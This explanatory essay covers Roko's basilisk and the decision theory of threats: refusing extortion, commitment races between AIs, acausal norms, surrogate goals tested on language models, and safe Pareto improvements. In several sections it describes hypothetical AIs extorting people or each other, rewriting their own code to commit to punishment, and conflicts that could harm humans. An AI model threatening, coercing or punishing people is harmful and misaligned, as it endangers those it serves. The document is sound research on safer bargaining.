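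Even in the versions of the story that people already tell, the machine demands different things. Roko's machine wanted donations to reduce existential risks, while in later retellings it demands help with AI research. Someone who thought AI research was the greatest of those risks could not do both.

Defenders have suggested ways around this. The rivals might agree to demand help for AI in general, or people might obey the best-known version of the basilisk. But such an agreement would have to include machines with very different goals, some of which might care about human welfare and refuse to join. Fame is also a poor guide to which one to obey, because although it affects which machine people fear, it has little to do with which one they build.

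Another suggestion, from an online critic of the basilisk, is that rival machines would compete for supporters by offering better terms. One might promise a reward as well as a punishment, another might ask for only a cent, and a third might drop the punishment. A reader replied that the machines would not have to keep these promises, which is also true of the threats. Nobody can check either, so the competition is only between stories that people have made up.

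Wanting to exist also doesn't affect how many machines would carry out the punishment. A machine could be glad that people had helped it and still see no point in harming those who hadn't. The counter-reply may therefore show that r₊ is slightly larger than r₋, but both could be extremely small.

Probably nobody can estimate the difference. In the example, it would disappear if r₊ were a tenth lower, and if r₊ were slightly lower still, complying would be the more dangerous choice. Nobody knows these probabilities even to within a factor of a thousand, but the target would certainly lose something by complying.

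Someone who sets no limit on H and counts every probability, however small, could still reply that their best guess very slightly favours complying. But the same rule would make them obey Yudkowsky's mugger, and then anyone else who described a worse punishment.

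## Refusing threats, and deterrence between minds that can read each other

Someone who refuses every threat, however large, can't be exploited by a stranger who invents ever larger threats. They don't need to tell real threats from bluffs, because the policy works by changing what a threatener can expect. A threatener that foresees refusal expects to gain nothing from a bluff and to lose E by making a real threat, so it does better to make no threat.

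If a target refuses whatever the threatener's policy is, p₁ and p₀ are both zero, so punishment isn't worthwhile no matter how many resources the threatener has. The bluff argument has the same conclusion, but it relies on people being unable to model a superintelligence (premise 4). A firm policy of refusal would make punishment not worthwhile even if people could read a superintelligence perfectly. Parfit's threat-ignorers protect themselves in this way.

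### A case of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher, who can predict perfectly from the AI's source code what it will do, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and herself at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She is cautious and will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the AI will pay.

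Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. If she foresaw a refusal, she would not release the virus, and the AI would lose nothing. A logical reasoner therefore refuses, because before releasing the virus the researcher examines the same procedure the AI would later use to decide whether to pay.

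Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. Suppose she correctly predicts whether an AI will pay with probability a, and releases the virus whenever she expects payment. An AI that pays loses $100a million on average, and one that refuses loses $150(1 − a) million. Refusing is therefore better if a exceeds 60%.

In their other blackmail case, nobody threatens anything. The AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming, and asks for $100 million in only two situations, which her message explains: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An evidential reasoner pays because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, although it does nothing to prevent one. It loses $100.2 million on average, while an AI that refuses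 loses $0.6 million. A person would be making a similar mistake if they helped to build a superintelligence because doing so felt like a sign that they would be safe.

Another, more ordinary reason to refuse is that giving in encourages others to extort you too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this is why many people have a strong intuition against giving in. Even a causal reasoner can refuse for this reason, but only if other threateners might learn that it gave in.

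### Whether to pay once the demand has arrived

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls the advice to refuse blackmail insane. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you are certain this will never happen again. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because you have already received the demand.

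Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The two sides also measure success across different groups. Those who pay do better among people who have received a blackmailer's demand, but those known to refuse may do better when the count includes people who never receive one. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should care about the wider count, but he thinks the result depends on the agent's surroundings. If somebody punished agents for following functional decision theory, the engineer should choose another theory. He adds that blackmailers would also tend to leave alone a vengeful causal reasoner that would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay. For a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner that cares what happens to others.

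*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an EA Forum post, describes the debate as an impasse and tries to resolve it by treating these theories as theories of commitment. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate whether to commit to refusing threats in advance from whether to pay once threatened. It can be worth making that commitment before anyone threatens you, and still be worth paying $1 if you didn't make it and the demand has come.

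Schwarz's example gives little support to obeying the basilisk. His victim has received a demand, knows who sent it and can end the danger by paying a dollar. Complying now with a future machine's threat could physically affect what the machine did later, so a causal reasoner would comply, but only with good reason to think that the threat was probably real.

### Complying just rarely enough

A target that always refuses will suffer badly if someone makes a real threat anyway. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats (without incentivizing them)*, argues that a target can sometimes comply, as long as it does so too rarely for anyone to gain by threatening it.

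The method comes from Yudkowsky's story *planecrash*, where children use it in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4. If responders always accepted $4, proposers would have no reason to offer more. So the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who would keep $6, then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer an even split. By the same rule, the responder can accept even a $1 offer with a probability slightly below 5/9.

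Samin applies the same method to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In his version, a fair agreement is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the fair agreement.

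For threats in general, let c be the chance that the target complies. A real threat gains B with probability c and loses E with probability 1 − c. Making no threat is worth 0, so threatening doesn't pay as long as cB − (1 − c)E is no more than 0, which means that

c ≤ E/(B + E).

With B = 100 and E = 1, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%, so the target has to refuse at least 99% of threats. In the stock-market case, the researcher would lose 150 to gain 100, so the limit is 60%. The limit is high in Chicken because a crash is terrible for both drivers. When punishment takes few resources, the limit is close to zero. If E were 10⁻²⁴ times B, the target could comply with only about one threat in 10²⁴.

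The limit is higher if the threatener has to spend money before it can make a real threat. If it needs a punishing device that costs K, the limit becomes (E + K)/(B + E). With K = 10, the target could comply with almost 11% of threats.

A bluffer never carries out the punishment, so it doesn't lose E when the target refuses. If it loses nothing else, its average gain is cB, which is positive whenever c is above zero. The limit is therefore zero, and even a target who gave in to one threat in a million would make bluffing worthwhile. A target who can't tell real threats from bluffs has to use this lower limit and refuse every time. Samin gives the same advice to anyone who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. A future machine would lose nothing when people refused its bluff, so against the basilisk his rule amounts to always refusing.

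A threatener might also get around the rule by asking repeatedly. In the discussion under Samin's post, one reply describes a proposer who asks for $9, gets it about half the time, and otherwise settles for an even split, averaging about $7. If a threatener repeated its demand up to 50 times before punishing anyone, a target who complied with probability 1/101 each time would have about a 39% chance of giving in at some point, so the limit has to apply to the whole series of demands.

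The rule applies only to threats. A bank that says it will repossess a house because it wants its money back is giving a warning in Parfit's sense, and a borrower who ignored it on principle would lose the house. One commenter pointed out that people should get out of the way of a rolling boulder, so threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that a boulder somebody had set rolling to make people swerve would count as a threat, and that a logical reasoner would not swerve. The target still has to work out whether somebody set the boulder rolling for that purpose. No one has shown how to derive Samin's results from a formal version of logical decision theory, and another commenter recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem about a year earlier.

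### Threateners that take no notice of refusal

A threatener might bind itself to threaten everyone and punish all who refuse, whatever it learns about them. One critic of Samin's argument observed that the two sides face much the same problem. Each would like to make the other give up by committing to a fixed policy, which for the target is refusing and for the threatener is punishing refusal.

| | Target always refuses | Target gives in to a fixed threat |
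|---|---|---|
| **Threatener always threatens and punishes** | Threatener −1, target −1,000 | Threatener +100, target −100 |
| **Threatener leaves firm refusers alone** | 0 each | Depends on whether it expects the target to give in |

If the target's policy really is fixed, the threatener loses 1 by threatening it. The threatener gains by binding itself only if this makes enough targets give in who would otherwise have refused. But when two fixed policies clash, the target loses 1,000. The critic suggested that targets might gain an advantage by cooperating with each other, but thought that other factors could favour threateners.

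Threateners can also misjudge their targets. Suppose that 1,000 of them try to predict whether a target will comply, and make a real threat only if they expect it to. If the target always complies and they all predict this correctly, it receives 1,000 threats and loses 100,000. If the target always refuses but 2% of them wrongly expect it to comply, it is punished 20 times and loses 20,000. Each of those 20 threateners also loses 1, so the mistake hurts both sides.

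Refusal is still much better than giving in in this example, and it would remain the better policy as long as fewer than 10% of the threateners made the mistake. That limit is D/H, so it falls as the punishment gets worse. With H = 20,000, it would be 0.5%. A policy of refusal therefore cannot guarantee safety from every possible threatener, especially if the punishments are extreme.

A machine with good records would know who had refused to help it. It could still wrongly think that some of them would have complied if its threat had been real. This mistake would matter only if the machine thought people could have recognised a real threat.

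### Commitment races

If committing to a policy is an advantage, each side may rush to commit before the other does. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same time, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that such races could be disastrous for agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. He calls these agents bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats.

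In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs separately change their own code so that they will heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the threshold. When they meet, they are locked into a war.

These two respectable definitions of a fair deal can easily conflict. Suppose each AI could gain up to 10 from a deal, but each unit the first AI takes above 5 reduces the other's maximum by 2. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives 5 to the first AI and 10 to the second. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is about 6.7 each. If the first AI insists on 6.7 and the second on 10, no deal can satisfy both, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

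Even a clever AI that sees this coming has a reason to act while it still knows too little, because if it waits to learn more, others may make commitments first. Kokotajlo adds that AIs could bind themselves more easily than people can, just by changing their code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but thinks it deserves much more attention.

Samin thinks his rule removes the reason to race to commit, because a target who follows it responds to a demand the same way whether or not the other side committed first. This works if threateners know the target's policy before they commit. A threatener that commits earlier has to guess what kind of target it will meet, and if it guesses wrong, the target's good policy comes too late to stop it.

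A future machine has no obvious way to win such a race against people alive today. By "first" and "later", Kokotajlo means the order in which agents learn about each other, not chronological order. An agent gives in to another agent's commitment because it has learned about that commitment. People cannot learn what an unbuilt machine is committed to, so the machine's commitment could not make them more likely to comply.

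### Superintelligences that can inspect each other

Unlike people, two superintelligences that could read each other's programs would each know whether the other would carry out a threat. Each side's choice would depend on what the other's program would actually do, as in a program equilibrium, so a bluff would fail, but a real threat might succeed without being carried out.

Kokotajlo likewise writes that bluffing is impossible when many others can observe an agent's thoughts. But the threatener could also read the target. If it found a firm policy of refusal, it would have no reason to make a threat. The result would depend on which policy each had adopted before reading the other, which is why commitment races matter more for minds that can read each other than for humans.

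The commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* was worried about this problem and thought it would arise whether or not the AIs shared human values. The commenter thought that fully understanding it would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. The commenter therefore wanted to protect and improve humanity's ability to do philosophy, so that humanity could make good decisions when the time came.

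People could suffer in such a conflict even if the threat were aimed at an AI. If an AI cared about human welfare, another AI might pressure it by threatening to harm humans. An AI that cared only about paperclips would give a threatener no such reason to harm people. Kokotajlo says that if an AI with human values got into fights with agents with other values, we might wish we had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

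### Norms against extortion

Andrew Critch is more hopeful. In *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that a civilisation should not fixate on trade with one particular mind, which might treat it badly, as in stories about the basilisk. If distant minds can reason about one another, there are probably many of them, so it is more efficient to work out what they would broadly value or tolerate. Together, these minds could support shared norms and refuse certain kinds of trade.

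Critch compares this to moral philosophy. Someone might support a norm on the condition that they would still support it after reflection, including on that condition. Critch uses Payor's lemma to argue that such reasoning, though it sounds circular, can reach a conclusion in a few steps. He thinks many ordinary human values probably arose through a rough version of this process.

A norm against extortion would be a natural candidate, since almost any mind could become a target. Suppose an AI gained 100 from a threat, but 20 others then refused to make trades that would each have been worth 10 to it. It would end up 100 worse off than if it had left its target alone. Such an embargo could deter an AI that would have ignored the target's own policy of refusal.

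However, the lemma applies only to agents that follow the rule it assumes, and powerful minds may not adopt a norm even if there is a persuasive argument for it. It is also unclear whether they would reason about each other through short arguments. Raemon calls the topic unsettled and mentions the view that superintelligences might rely on other kinds of models.

Humans might also fall outside the norm. People respect each other's boundaries partly because victims can retaliate, and humans might be unable to retaliate against a superintelligence. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, and says humans probably can't take part in this society yet. Adults generally protect children because they care about them. If the adults followed norms only out of fear of each other, the child would have little protection.

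Even then, a superintelligence would not have a reason to threaten people who couldn't recognise a real threat just because they were unprotected. The norms matter more for AIs that could recognise one, and for any people whose welfare those AIs cared about.

### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make the punishments harmless in case AIs do threaten each other. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives their AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky considered a similar idea independently.

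*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner who lets an AI make some decisions. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. Suppose the owner has told the AI to care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work as the original and would cost the same to carry out, but the owner would lose nothing if the competitor carried it out.

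With the usual numbers, the surrogate goal lowers H from 1,000 to 0 for the owner, but the AI still acts as if H were 1,000. B, E and D stay the same. If the AI gives in to 90% of real threats, the owner loses 190 on average without the surrogate goal and 90 with it. A surrogate goal does not prevent extortion, because the owner still loses 100 whenever the AI gives in.

Threateners must also believe that the AI really cares about the surrogate goal. The owner will be tempted to make the AI ignore threats to burn money, because burning it wouldn't harm the owner. If the competitor suspects this, it will go back to threatening to run advertisements. Even a competitor who trusts the AI has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less likely to give in to the original kind of threat. But a competitor who had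 not noticed the surrogate goal would then face an AI that refused more often than its owner wanted.

They tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Each scenario included an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A model that successfully adopted the surrogate goal would respond to the threat to burn money as it had responded to the ordinary threat before adopting the goal.

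The simplest method was to explain the goal in the model's instructions, which worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses, worked best. A three-step method was a close second:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, it responds to the rewritten scenario.

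The fresh conversation hides from the model that the threat is harmless, which could otherwise make it less likely to give in. A fourth method, which added training for the rewriting step, also did better than simple instructions.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested the models in 1,216 scenarios where they could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, to check that they didn't start protecting banknotes in general. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. It also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, so they favour it overall.

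The experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might also negotiate or prepare a defence. The experiments tested only the target's responses, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose the harmless threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

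*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies AIs that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. If their usual strategies would lead to a bad result, their programs renegotiate to try to find an outcome that is better for both. The method is meant to guarantee each side a minimum payoff even when the two want different deals.

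Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use what they call token games in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In one example, two players are about to play Chicken, and the second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this, because swerving is always better. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, and the players can share it if they agree beforehand.

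Before the real game, each player secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve". They have committed themselves to carry out whatever actions and payments the agreement assigns to the two words. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9 each | −2 each |
| **One dares, the other swerves** | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving |
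| **Both swerve** | 3 each | 4 each |

For every outcome, the payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The players' incentives therefore have the same structure as before, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that each player will write whatever they would have done in the original game. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better. If one player writes "dare" and the other "swerve", the second player concedes in the real game, and a payment divides the 8 into 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, which gives each −2 on average. The agreement has to keep some risk of a crash, or the players would have more reason to write "dare" than they had to dare in the original game.

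An outside party can sometimes remove even this danger. In Chicken without the option to concede, the players' total is −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. Before they play, the players sell a contract under which, if both write "dare", they will choose a safe outcome in the real game but pay the contract's holder 24. That leaves each of them with −9, as if they had crashed. In the equilibrium where each player dares one time in six, the contract pays out once in 36 games on average, so it is worth 24/36, or two-thirds. If a buyer pays that price, the players' average total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible, and nobody crashes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a contract can help in almost every game where the players' total isn't fixed, given a buyer who thinks every outcome of the original game is possible.

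In tests on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player, token games with payments made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. These results assume that players can make binding agreements and transfer value to each other without losses or limits.

Players may still disagree about which safe improvement to use, since one might benefit the first player more and another the second. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tended to make this choice harder, because payments can also shift gains between players. The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make such agreements more likely, and published a research agenda in April. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, outside participants stressed that the basic concepts still needed clarifying and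 that researchers should test AI models for clearly bad bargaining behaviour.
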